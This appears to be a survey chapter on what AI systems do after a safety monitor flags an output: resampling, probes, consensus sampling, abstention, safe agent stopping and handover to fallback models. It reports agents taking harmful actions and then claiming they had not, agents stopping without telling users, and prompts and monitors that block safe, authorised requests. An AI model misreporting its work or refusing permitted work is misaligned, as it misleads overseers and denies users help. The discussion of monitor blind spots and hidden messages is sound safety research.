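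Knowing from the first flag whether another try could work would save time. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied this with two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. They restarted the models from many points in each failed attempt and measured how often the continuations succeeded. In more than half of the failures, the model had almost no chance even from the beginning. In others, one step ruined an attempt that could have succeeded. In the rest, the near misses, the model could still have reached a correct answer throughout.

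They then trained a probe to predict whether an attempt would end in a correct answer. On the larger model, it caught about 53% of the near misses but only about 19% of the attempts that a single step had ruined, and it did about as badly on the hopeless ones. Missing those attempts is bad for detection but useful for resampling, because a flagged attempt is more likely to be a near miss. But a second probe, trained differently on the same activations, ranked near misses as riskier less often than it did ruined attempts. A team therefore can't assume that its own probe's flags favour the cases that another try would fix.

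### The ceiling on accuracy, and later answers to it

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the ceiling to argue against the popular hope that a weak model could match a strong one if it tried often enough. They studied programming tasks, accepting a program if it passed a standard set of tests and using a much larger set to check whether it was correct. A wrong program that passes the standard tests corresponds to a monitor's miss.

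The argument compares how often a strong model's first program is correct with how often a weak model's program is correct, given that it passes the standard tests. If the strong model's rate is higher, the weak model can't match it with any number of samples, because resampling only produces more programs that pass. In many cases, the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best cap on tries when wrong answers do harm. They gave each accepted correct program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong one a penalty of between 0 and 8, with no penalty for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. This happens because, as in the table of repeated flags, the model solves easy tasks in the first few tries, so later tries go mostly to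 hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. At a penalty of 4, a try is worthwhile only if the chance that an accepted draw is bad is below 20%, which would allow three tries in that table.

The experiments covered only programming, and the best cap varied between models for reasons Stroebl and colleagues couldn't identify. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any monitor that misses something.

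Iyengar accepts the ceiling and tries to plan around it. A team first labels a small pilot set, with several draws per task, and estimates how p and the monitor's error rates vary between tasks. It then chooses the model, number of draws, threshold and number of checks that should work best within the budget. On new tasks, the recommended version of this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule in the comparison fell short by at least 2.5 points in at least one case.

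Iyengar's simulations also show that giving a hard task more tries sometimes helps. On a set of programming contests, a policy that moved unused tries from solved tasks to unsolved ones raised the success rate by about half a point over a fixed plan. The tests rarely accepted a wrong program, and a wrong answer scored no worse than no answer, but neither condition holds for dangerous medical advice.

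Using the extra computation to check answers has had mixed results. When Iyengar used nine votes from language model judges to decide on each answer, instead of one vote, the success rate on difficult science questions rose by up to 4.8 points, but it hardly changed on mathematics problems. A third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight available judges, so adding votes mostly repeated the same mistake.

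The detection rate also depends on the primary model. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check answers to school mathematics problems from models of different sizes. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but they were harder to spot. For checkers that give a score, re-tuning the threshold may be enough to prevent this. Iyengar found that, with a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed a stronger model's wrong answers more often. With the threshold adjusted to each answering model, only nine did.

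The monitor can't measure how well resampling works, because every answer the system delivers has already passed it. Rajput and colleagues observed this problem in a related system, which replaced the answers its checker rejected with a stronger model's answers and retrained the weaker model on them. According to the checker, about 3% of the delivered answers were wrong, but the true figure was between 14% and 32%.

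### Choosing the lowest score

In best-of-K, the candidate with the lowest score may be good, or it may be bad in a way the monitor misses. Drawing more candidates makes the system more likely to find and select one of these missed bad outputs. Best-of-K may therefore not be safer than accepting the first draw that passes, even though it compares several candidates.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out when this happens. Suppose the risk scores of good and bad answers both follow bell curves. Bad answers have a higher average score, by an amount D, but their scores also vary more, with a standard deviation of σ_bad against σ_good. With few draws, the averages matter most and the lowest score usually belongs to a good answer. With many draws, the extremes matter most, and the wider curve reaches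 further down. The lowest bad score catches up with the lowest good score at roughly

K = exp(D² / (2(σ_bad − σ_good)²)).

If D = 2, σ_good = 1 and σ_bad = 2, that is about seven draws. If σ_bad is 1.5, it is about 3,000. The formula is an approximation for large K, so it gives a rough scale rather than an exact cap. A team can estimate both spreads from labelled draws to find out whether it has this problem. Under these assumptions, the problem doesn't arise if the good answers' scores vary more than the bad ones'.

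Iyengar's measurements show that choosing the answer with the best combined score from many weak checkers can work better or worse than using language model judges. On a set of mathematics problems, this method gave 86% to 93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On the difficult science questions, it gave about 43%, which was worse than a single check by one judge.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two versions of resampling in theory. A checker's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. For a given request, the shape of this curve determines the accuracy of both versions. The paper also proves that accepting the first draw below a threshold beats best-of-K for the same amount of computation. The threshold version can also stop early, which matters when a user is waiting.

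### Cases rescued and cases broken

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested resampling with a probe and counted both the harm and the benefit. A program generated 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and 900 corrupted versions, in which one of the model's earlier steps contains a wrong result, such as a number that is off by one or in the wrong unit. The model then continued from the corrupted text.

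They trained a probe on each model's activations to detect the corruption and measured it by AUROC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then tested whether the same probe could predict failure, meaning the model got the corrupted version wrong after getting the clean version right.

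| Model variant | AUROC for detecting the error | AUROC for predicting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.993 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning before it answers | 0.989 | 0.50 |

When Goel and colleagues left one type of error out of the training data, the probe still detected that type with an AUROC above 0.91 in every model. But it did not indicate which errors would make the final answer wrong.

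The failure result rests on fewer cases because the four standard variants solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers that corruption could turn wrong. The reasoning variant solved 13% of the clean problems and 1% of the corrupted ones. It wrote about 90 tokens per answer, which is very short for a reasoning model, so a length limit may have cut it off. The near-chance figures are consistent across the models, but stronger models might give different results.

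Goel and colleagues then let the probe trigger three responses, up to three times per problem. They counted the cases each response turned from wrong to right (rescued) and from right to wrong (broken), as Vasudev and colleagues did for agents. On 65 corrupted problems with Qwen2.5-3B, the results were:

| Response to a flag | Rescued | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt: tell the model to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
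| Replace-prior: generate the previous step again and continue from the new version | 21 | 16 | +5 |
| Branch-and-pick: draw four versions of the next step and keep the one with the lowest probe score | 4 | 1 | +3 |

Branch-and-pick also rescued four cases and broke none on Llama-3.1-8B, and Goel and colleagues favour it because it does little damage. On the Qwen figures, replace-prior is better if the harm of breaking a good answer is less than about 1.13 times the benefit of rescuing a bad one, and branch-and-pick is better above that threshold. Most products would fall above it, since users who lose a correct answer have reason to blame the safeguard.

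The counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If a response were equally likely to rescue or break a case, four rescues and no breaks would happen one time in 16. Branch-and-pick also used roughly ten times as much compute for inference, because the probe fired on almost every corrupted problem and each firing required four more draws. All four draws continue from the same corrupted step, which may explain why so few of them led to a right answer.

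Replace-prior removes the corrupted step, and the probe then fired on only 32% to 39% of the problems instead of 96% to 100%. Accuracy did not improve correspondingly. A system that accepts any output the monitor no longer flags would have counted most of these problems as repaired.

The results also depended on the type of error. Replace-prior rescued seven cases and broke one when the error was a wrong unit, but rescued two and broke four when it was a confusion about percentages. Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response by error type, but they have no classifier to identify it, and each group contained only 9 to 16 problems.

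Better detection wouldn't have solved the problem for agents either. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would have raised their agents' success rates by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because correcting an agent midway has drawbacks of its own. They recommend letting runs finish and choosing among them when interruptions would make more runs fail than they would save. This requires that the runs take no irreversible actions or that they can be tried in a simulated environment.

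### Sampling where several models agree

A monitor that misses a certain kind of bad answer will miss it on every draw. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a form of resampling that needs no monitor. It uses k different models and compares the probabilities they give to the same output. The method targets harm that nobody can see in the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image.

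The designers choose a number s, the number of models they believe to be safe, without having to know which ones those are. In each round, the software picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and computes the probability that each of the k models would have written exactly that answer. It accepts the answer with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

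Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. If the models give an answer probabilities of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the software accepts it with probability 0.275/0.30, or 92%. If a tampered model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the others give it 0.001 and 0.002, the software accepts it with probability of about 0.5%. If no answer is accepted after R rounds, the system abstains.

Kalai and colleagues proved that, after R rounds, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", even one that nobody has written down, but it requires at least s of the models to be safe on the request. If each safe model has a one-in-a-million chance of inserting a hidden flaw, the risk after ten rounds is at most one in 100,000. If each model gives wrong advice about a drug combination 20% of the time, the bound for ten rounds is 200%,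 which guarantees nothing. Models that learned the same false claim from the same websites will agree on it, so checking for consensus can't detect this common-cause failure.

The safe models' probabilities also need to overlap, or the system will abstain nearly all the time. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, each round succeeds at least 10% of the time, so the chance of abstaining is at most 35% after ten rounds and 4% after 30. The overlap can be tiny for long free text, because two good models will rarely give similar probabilities to the same 300 words. The method therefore suits short, constrained outputs better. In the medicines case, it could choose between "safe together" and "not safe together", but it could not write the explanation.

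In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling returned none. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. The two honest sources were the same image model, so their outputs overlapped far more than those of independently built models would.

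*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that abstaining so often makes the method less useful, and proposes a version that always answers. If every round fails, the software returns a candidate it had rejected. This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the chance that every round fails multiplied by the chance that the forced answer is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as the number of rounds grows. But with five rounds and a 10% chance of acceptance in each, the system would have to force an answer 59% of the time.

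## Stopping or declining to answer

Most systems refuse to answer when they run out of resampling attempts. Refusal is the simplest response to a flag because it needs no second model. Its consequences depend on how much the model has already written or done.

### Four ways to stop

| Response | What the user or calling program receives | State left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing before any output | A fixed message, or a refusal in the model's own words | Nothing outside has changed, but the request is still in the conversation |
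| Cutting off mid-answer | The text so far, perhaps with a signal that it is incomplete | A fragment on the screen or in the program's memory |
| Giving a partial or high-level answer | An ordinary answer without the risky part | A finished answer, though the user may not notice the omission |
| Halting an agent's task | A final message, or only an idle session | Files, bookings and payments exactly as the agent left them |

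A calling program can easily mistake a stop for a success. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, when a classifier cuts Claude off mid-answer, the program receives the text so far, the status code for a successful request, and a field that gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Software that checks only for error codes will miss the stop and may save the fragment as a full answer. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text. When a classifier refuses a turn in one of Anthropic's hosted agents, the session goes idle, sometimes with the same stop reason as a normal turn, so the program must also check a second field.

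Even when Claude's classifiers refuse a request before any output, the request stays in the conversation. The program must remove or rephrase it, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the classifiers will keep refusing.

A partial answer is often the kindest of the four responses. In the medicines case, it could explain how drugs interact and refer the user to a pharmacist, without saying whether the two medicines are safe together. But a model has to write it, so it is slower than a fixed message and can contain new mistakes.

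### Coverage and risk

Selective prediction describes abstention with two numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a model would get 20 of 100 questions wrong, answering all of them gives 100% coverage and 20% risk. Withholding the answers with the highest risk scores lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if those answers are wrong more often than the rest.

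| Coverage | Wrong answers given | Risk | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 20% | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 10% | 8 |
| 50% | 2 | 4% | 32 |
| 20% | 1 | 5% | 61 |

Plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. Chow's rule picks one point on it based on the penalties assigned to errors and refusals. In this example, risk rises at the low-coverage end of the curve because one wrong answer has a very low risk score. Lowering coverage from 50% to 20% withholds 29 right answers and only one wrong one.

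Counting wrong answers without looking at coverage can be misleading because, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out, withholding answers at random also reduces the number of wrong ones. In the example, withholding a random half would cut the wrong answers from 20 to about 10, but the risk would still be 20%. A fair comparison of two systems sets them to the same coverage or uses the areas under their curves.

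There is also a minimum amount of abstention that no monitor can avoid. If a model is wrong on a fraction μ of questions and the target risk is α, the best possible monitor withholds only wrong answers, and it must withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of all questions. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this before anything else. In the example, a 10% risk requires withholding at least 11% of questions, and the imperfect monitor needs 20%. On a task of finding names in news text, Kotte's figures give a minimum of 15.6% for a model with 72 billion parameters and 35.6% for one with 3 billion.

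Real systems withhold many good answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested a method in which the model checks its own reasoning before committing to an answer. The method withheld answers to 12.3% of questions. Ordinary step-by-step prompting would have answered only 31.3% of those questions incorrectly, so the method withheld about two right answers for every wrong one.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

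A curve measured on a few hundred questions depends partly on chance, so a threshold read directly off it may be unreliable. Conformal methods add a margin to account for this.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, had Google's Gemini Pro answer each question several times and then judge how many of its answers agreed. If too few did, the system abstained. To choose the threshold, they used n calibration questions with known answers. For each candidate threshold, let W be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

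(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The 1 is added in case the system gets the next question wrong. With 199 calibration questions and a target of 5%, W can be at most 9. On average over calibration sets, the system will then give wrong answers to at most 5% of new questions, however poor the agreement score is, though a poor score will make it abstain more.

That 5% is a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones. If the system answers only 20% of questions, a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Kotte bounds the risk among the answers given, which is what a user who receives one cares about. In the simplest version, the system must satisfy

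measured risk + √(ln(2/δ) / 2m) ≤ α,

where m is the number of calibration questions it answers and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With m = 400 and δ = 10%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so a team that wants to guarantee 10% must measure 3.9% or less. Kotte also tests tighter bounds that certify more systems.

Both guarantees assume that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, in the same mix. Kotte calibrated on one dataset and tested on another. In the 16 transfers where the model's overall error rate exceeded the target, the system missed the target 14 times. A low average error rate can also hide a high rate in one group, such as questions about children's doses in a medicines chatbot. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set one threshold to keep the overall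 error rate below 10%. After a moderate change in the mix of questions, the system broke the limit for individual groups in 47% of trials. These guarantees offer little protection against attackers, who look for requests unlike anything in the calibration set.

### How well models abstain on their own

A monitor would have fewer outputs to flag if models declined to answer at the right moments on their own. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 milligrams per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones, and extra training in reasoning made models abstain 24% less on average. Models often expressed doubts in their reasoning but left them out of the final answer. A system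 prompt describing when to abstain helped.

The models in that test are now old, and newer work suggests that the problem lies partly in the training rewards. If only right answers earn a reward, guessing always beats admitting ignorance. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave declining a value c between that of a wrong answer (0) and a right one (1). With standard training methods, this often produced models that declined everything. They therefore trained the model to maximise

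(1 − c) log P(right) + c log(1 − P(wrong)).

The first term falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, which pushes the model away from always declining. On competition mathematics, the most cautious setting cut a small model's wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%. Right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points, but the model had few to lose. These figures imply that, at this setting, the model attempted at most 27% of the problems and got at least a third of those wrong.

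The same model, without training on unanswerable questions, scored 0.677 on the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, while a standard model of the same size scored 0.590. The score penalises both missed and needless abstentions.

A model may abstain often whether or not it has good reason to. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, once with the correct option included and once with it removed. With the correct option included, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% depending on the model. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average.

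A model may have to abstain because the question is unclear, it lacks the knowledge, or an answer would do harm. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies how these reasons appear in a model's activations. The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ in one or two phrases; for example, one might name a real novel and the other an invented one. They took the average difference in activations as a direction. Adding a direction in the middle layers generally made the model abstain more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

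Steering that targets one reason for refusing can also affect another. When the direction for harm was subtracted, the model stopped admitting that it didn't know a fictional film character and invented an actress who played her. An operator who steers a model to refuse less could therefore also get more made-up facts. The experiments covered only two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters.

Steering a model toward abstention can make it abstain when it should answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found a steering direction that raised abstention to between 88% and 98% on questions where abstaining was appropriate, but also raised it from about 10% to between 64% and 90% on small talk. One model, greeted with "Hey man, what's up?", replied that there was no prior conversation. A fixed refusal after a flag is more predictable than steering.

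Agents often fail to stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are nearly identical, but one contains a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail or a broken tool. Across the models, agents acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and abstained correctly on 59.1% of the tasks they should have declined. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only required a report.

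When the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received that reason in a tool result. A monitor that reads tool results could raise a flag at that point.

### When stopping is safe

In runtime assurance, halting can serve as the fallback only if the system stays safe afterwards with nobody in control. A car stopped in an empty car park meets this condition, but an aircraft in flight does not, so Auto GCAS flies a recovery manoeuvre instead.

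If the system stops a chat answer before any text appears, the user is usually no worse off than before asking and can look elsewhere. But a user who writes that nobody would care if they disappeared may be in danger whether or not the software replies. A message such as "I can't help with that" could feel like another rejection. If the program then clears the conversation, whoever replies next won't know what the user said. Designers can prepare a different fixed message for these cases, with a crisis line number, and keep the conversation open.

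Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches of 500. It copies each batch, then deletes the originals. A monitor raises a flag after the agent has copied the 13th batch but before it has deleted that batch's originals. If the software kills the agent there, 6,000 records exist only in the new database, 3,500 only in the old one, and 500 in both. The website still reads the old database, so until someone steps in, 6,000 customers can't log in, and mismatches between the duplicates will build up as people update one copy and not the other.

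Whether an agent can stop safely often depends on the order of its steps. In one task by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Stopping at that point leaves the traveller with no flight, so the models should have checked the new booking first. In the database example, the agent could copy everything, switch the website over, and delete the originals last. The old database would remain complete until the switch, so the software could halt the agent at any time before then without locking customers out.

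### Designing a safe stop

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of vehicles. If a check fails, a supervisor program sends no command to the vehicle, gives a short explanation and alerts a person. An agent that has already changed things needs a longer procedure. For the database, it might go like this:

1. Block the agent's new actions and withdraw its credentials. The clean-up program needs credentials of its own, or this step would also prevent the repair.
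2. Finish or undo the current step. If the flag concerns the copying itself, the program deletes the 500 new copies. Otherwise it can delete the 500 originals.
3. Restore service, for example by copying the 6,000 moved records back, and release any locks that keep other programs waiting.
4. Record what the agent completed, what the clean-up changed and why the agent stopped.
5. Tell the user what is done, what is not, and what they need to decide.

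The second step is harder when nobody knows whether the last action went through. If a connection drops during a payment, sending the payment again may charge the customer twice. Nowaczyk recommends tools that recognise a repeated request by its identifier and carry it out only once. He also recommends writing down each intended action before starting it, so that the clean-up program has a record of where to look.

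Agents often stop without clearly telling the user. Liu and colleagues found that, in tasks where agents should have abstained, 17.8% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a clear refusal or question, so the user might assume that the work was done. In another 2.6%, the agent took the harmful action and then claimed it had not. The message to the user should therefore be based on the log of tool calls rather than the agent's account.

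*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that stopping should usually mean pausing the task and taking a next step. The paper's software checks each tool call before it runs. If a required detail is missing, the software asks the user for it. If the state of the system is uncertain, it makes a limited check. If the action needs approval, it describes the action and asks for approval. It hands the task to a person when these measures fail, and logs the blocked tool, the unmet condition and the outcome.

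### The price of refusing too often

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this design on 120 hazardous requests and 24 safe ones that the user had explicitly authorised. With no safeguard, GPT-4o held back on 53% of the hazardous requests and completed 19 of the safe ones. When its prompt told it to pause before risky actions, it held back on 83% but completed only one safe request. With the external check, it held back on 90% and completed 22. Across seven models, the check still prevented between 8% and 25% of the safe requests. The percentages for safe requests are rough because there were only 24, but the drop from 19 to one is too large to be chance.

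The system can refuse with a fixed message immediately, without waiting for another model to write a replacement. The message also can't introduce a new error, and it still works when the other model is overloaded. Refusing is therefore a good default when every other response fails or comes too late.

Declining to answer is harder to justify as the usual response to a flag. A user who gets no answer to a question about two drugs still has both drugs and may guess. When harm is rare, most flags can be false, so most of the people refused may have asked something the model would have answered well. Anthropic advises developers to have their programs retry a refused request on another Claude model instead of showing the refusal, since retrying on the same model usually produces another refusal.

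## Handing over to another model, and whether it can be relied on

When a monitor flags a harmless question by mistake, the user can still get an answer if the question goes to a second model instead of being refused. Anthropic hands flagged requests to another model in every app that offers its Fable models, and OpenAI has done the same with one of its coding models.

### Anthropic's handover, step by step

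The flag comes from a cascade like those described earlier. In Claude Opus 5, for example, a probe reads the activations on every request and a second model judges whatever the probe flags, according to the news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a web page can trigger a handover even if the user typed nothing suspicious.

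When the classifiers decline a request, the calling program usually receives a category along with the refusal. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, help with building competing language models, attempts to extract Claude's private reasoning, and other harms. Developers can let Anthropic choose the fallback model for each category, or name up to three models for the software to try in order. Some categories have no recommended fallback. For example, if a user asks Claude to write out its private reasoning word for word, the request stays refused.

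In Anthropic's own apps, the main routes are:

| Model that the user chose | Flag for cybersecurity | Flag for biology |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No handover |

Anthropic's user help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* gives the routes for the two older Fable models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same routes for the newest one, released on 9 November 2026.

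In June, Anthropic supported automatic handover only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 now hands biology questions to Opus 5 instead, so people with harmless questions get a newer model. Cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, perhaps because they might be flagged a second time if they went to Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has its own cybersecurity classifiers, which hand over to Opus 4.8.

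What the fallback model sees depends on when the flag comes and on how the program delivers the answer:

| When the classifier intervenes | What the fallback model sees | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| Before any output | The conversation | An answer from the fallback model |
| Midway through a streamed answer | The conversation and the text written so far | The primary model's text, then the fallback model's continuation |
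| Midway through an answer that the program delivers whole | The conversation, without the partial answer | An answer from the fallback model |

In a streamed handover, the fallback model receives only the text of the partial answer, not the primary model's private reasoning or the results of any tools used in that answer. If the primary model ran a web search and wrote half a sentence about the results, the fallback model has to finish the sentence without them. Leaving out the reasoning has an advantage, since it may contain the mistake that led to the flag.

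The handover also takes time. When a flag comes before any output, the user waits through the declined attempt before seeing the first word. The fallback model must then process the conversation from the beginning, because it can't use the computations stored for the primary model. If it reads 10,000 tokens a second, a 60,000-token conversation adds six seconds. In most cases, Anthropic gives developers a credit for the extra cost.

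In the apps, users see a notice about the switch and a label on the answer showing which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

Developers who connect their own programs to Claude have to set up the handover themselves. Until they do, a flagged request to Fable 5.2 ends in a refusal. With the handover in place, each response names the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where the switch happened and which category caused it. In a streamed answer, the opening message is sent before any switch and names the primary model, so a program that records only that message will attribute a handed-over answer to the wrong model.

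### How OpenAI reroutes requests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI could not rule out that the model was capable of automating serious cyberattacks, so it added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then judges how risky it is. OpenAI sends some of the high-risk traffic to a less capable model.

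Vaughan (2026) identifies that model as GPT-5.2 in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. Repeated flags can send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security, until the user verifies their identity through a trusted-access programme or OpenAI lifts the restriction. The programme exists because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in code, which could be a step toward fixing or exploiting them.

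Vaughan also describes a notice in the product and a log field that names the model, but at least one user experienced the switch as silent. In *Ask HN* (2026), a forum thread, a Codex subscriber reports that the model became slower and felt different during the afternoon of 12 February. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. One complaint can't show how often the notice failed to appear, but it does show that users need to be told about the switch even when the logs record it.

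OpenAI treats some later models differently. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that after suspicious activity, developers using GPT-5.6 Cyber or GPT-6 Cyber may receive an error or temporarily lose access, rather than get an answer from another model. For certain GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI shows a message warning that extra safety checks may take time and offering a retry with a faster model that may be less capable. The user can then choose whether to switch or wait.

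ChatGPT has also used a handover for people in distress. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI argued that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

### What makes the fallback safer

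A fallback model can be safer because it is less capable in a dangerous field, because it behaves better, or because the software allows it to do less. Anthropic's handovers rely mainly on the first of these. Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 because that model has less biological capability than Fable 5 and so can't help a malicious user as much. Cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model than Opus 5. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, substantially outperforms even Opus 5 on almost all its cybersecurity tests.

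There is little evidence that Opus 4.8 behaves better in general than the model underlying Fable 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or helping them misuse the model, was about equally rare in both. If a monitor catches an agent lying about its work, handing over to Opus 4.8 might still help, because a different model may not repeat the same lie.

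The evidence that GPT-5.2 is less dangerous than GPT-5.3-Codex is mixed. OpenAI's headline comparison is from the Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 80% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 passed 47%. However, the 47% treats four scenarios with no recorded result for GPT-5.2 as failures. On the 11 scenarios with results for both models, the score was 10 to 7. Irregular, a security company, found no such advantage on its own tasks:

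| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range, scenarios with results for both models | 10 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular doesn't appear to have run both models with the same software, which may explain some of the differences in their results. GPT-5.2 may be worse at long attacks but just as good at the individual steps. It also followed OpenAI's cybersecurity policy slightly more often than GPT-5.3-Codex, so part of its safety as a fallback comes from its behaviour.

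A less capable model is a poor fallback in the medicines case, where the user isn't trying to do harm and the danger is that the model gets the facts wrong. An older model may well get them wrong too. The designers would do better with a more accurate model, or with one restricted to quoting entries from a database of drug interactions. For an agent, they could restrict the fallback to reading files and drafting changes for someone else to approve. The right fallback depends on whether the harm would come from a user's intentions, a model's behaviour or a lack of knowledge.

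### The risk that remains

Let p be the chance that the primary model's output would be harmful, d the chance that the monitor catches a harmful output in time, and q the chance that the fallback also does harm in a case the monitor caught. As in the earlier calculation of how many bad continuations still end badly, the remaining risk adds the cases that the monitor misses to those that the fallback mishandles:

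p[(1 − d) + dq].

With the same monitor (d = 0.95), the bracket is 0.069 when q is 0.02 and 0.525 when q is 0.5. A good fallback prevents about 93% of the harm, and a poor one prevents less than half.

Improving the fallback helps more than improving the monitor when the fallback is poor, but less when it is already good. With q = 0.5, raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% reduces the bracket only from 0.525 to 0.505, while halving q reduces it to about 0.29. With q = 0.02, the same improvement in detection reduces the bracket from 0.069 to 0.030, while halving q reduces it only to about 0.06.

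Testing the fallback on ordinary questions can underestimate q, the rate at which it does harm in cases where the primary model did harm and the monitor caught it. Suppose the primary model and the fallback each give harmful advice on 200 of 10,000 questions, and 100 of those questions are the same. A team that tests the fallback on all 10,000 will measure an error rate of 2%, but the fallback receives mostly questions that the primary model got wrong, and its error rate on those is 50%. To measure q, the team has to replay such cases, giving the fallback the same conversation and the same partial answer. Showing with 95% confidence that q is below 2% takes about 150 cases without a failure.

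The formula leaves out the harm a fallback does after false alarms. Suppose a medicines chatbot answers 100,000 questions, and the primary model alone would get 1,000 wrong. With d = 0.95 and q = 0.02, 69 of those bad answers remain. If the monitor also flags 5% of the 99,000 good answers, the fallback replaces 4,950 of them. If 2% of the replacements are wrong, that adds 99 bad answers, more than the original 69. The system still reduces the total from 1,000 to 168, but most of the remaining errors are on questions the primary model would have answered correctly. This problem hardly arises with weapons or hacking, since a poor answer to a harmless biology question doesn't help anyone build a weapon.

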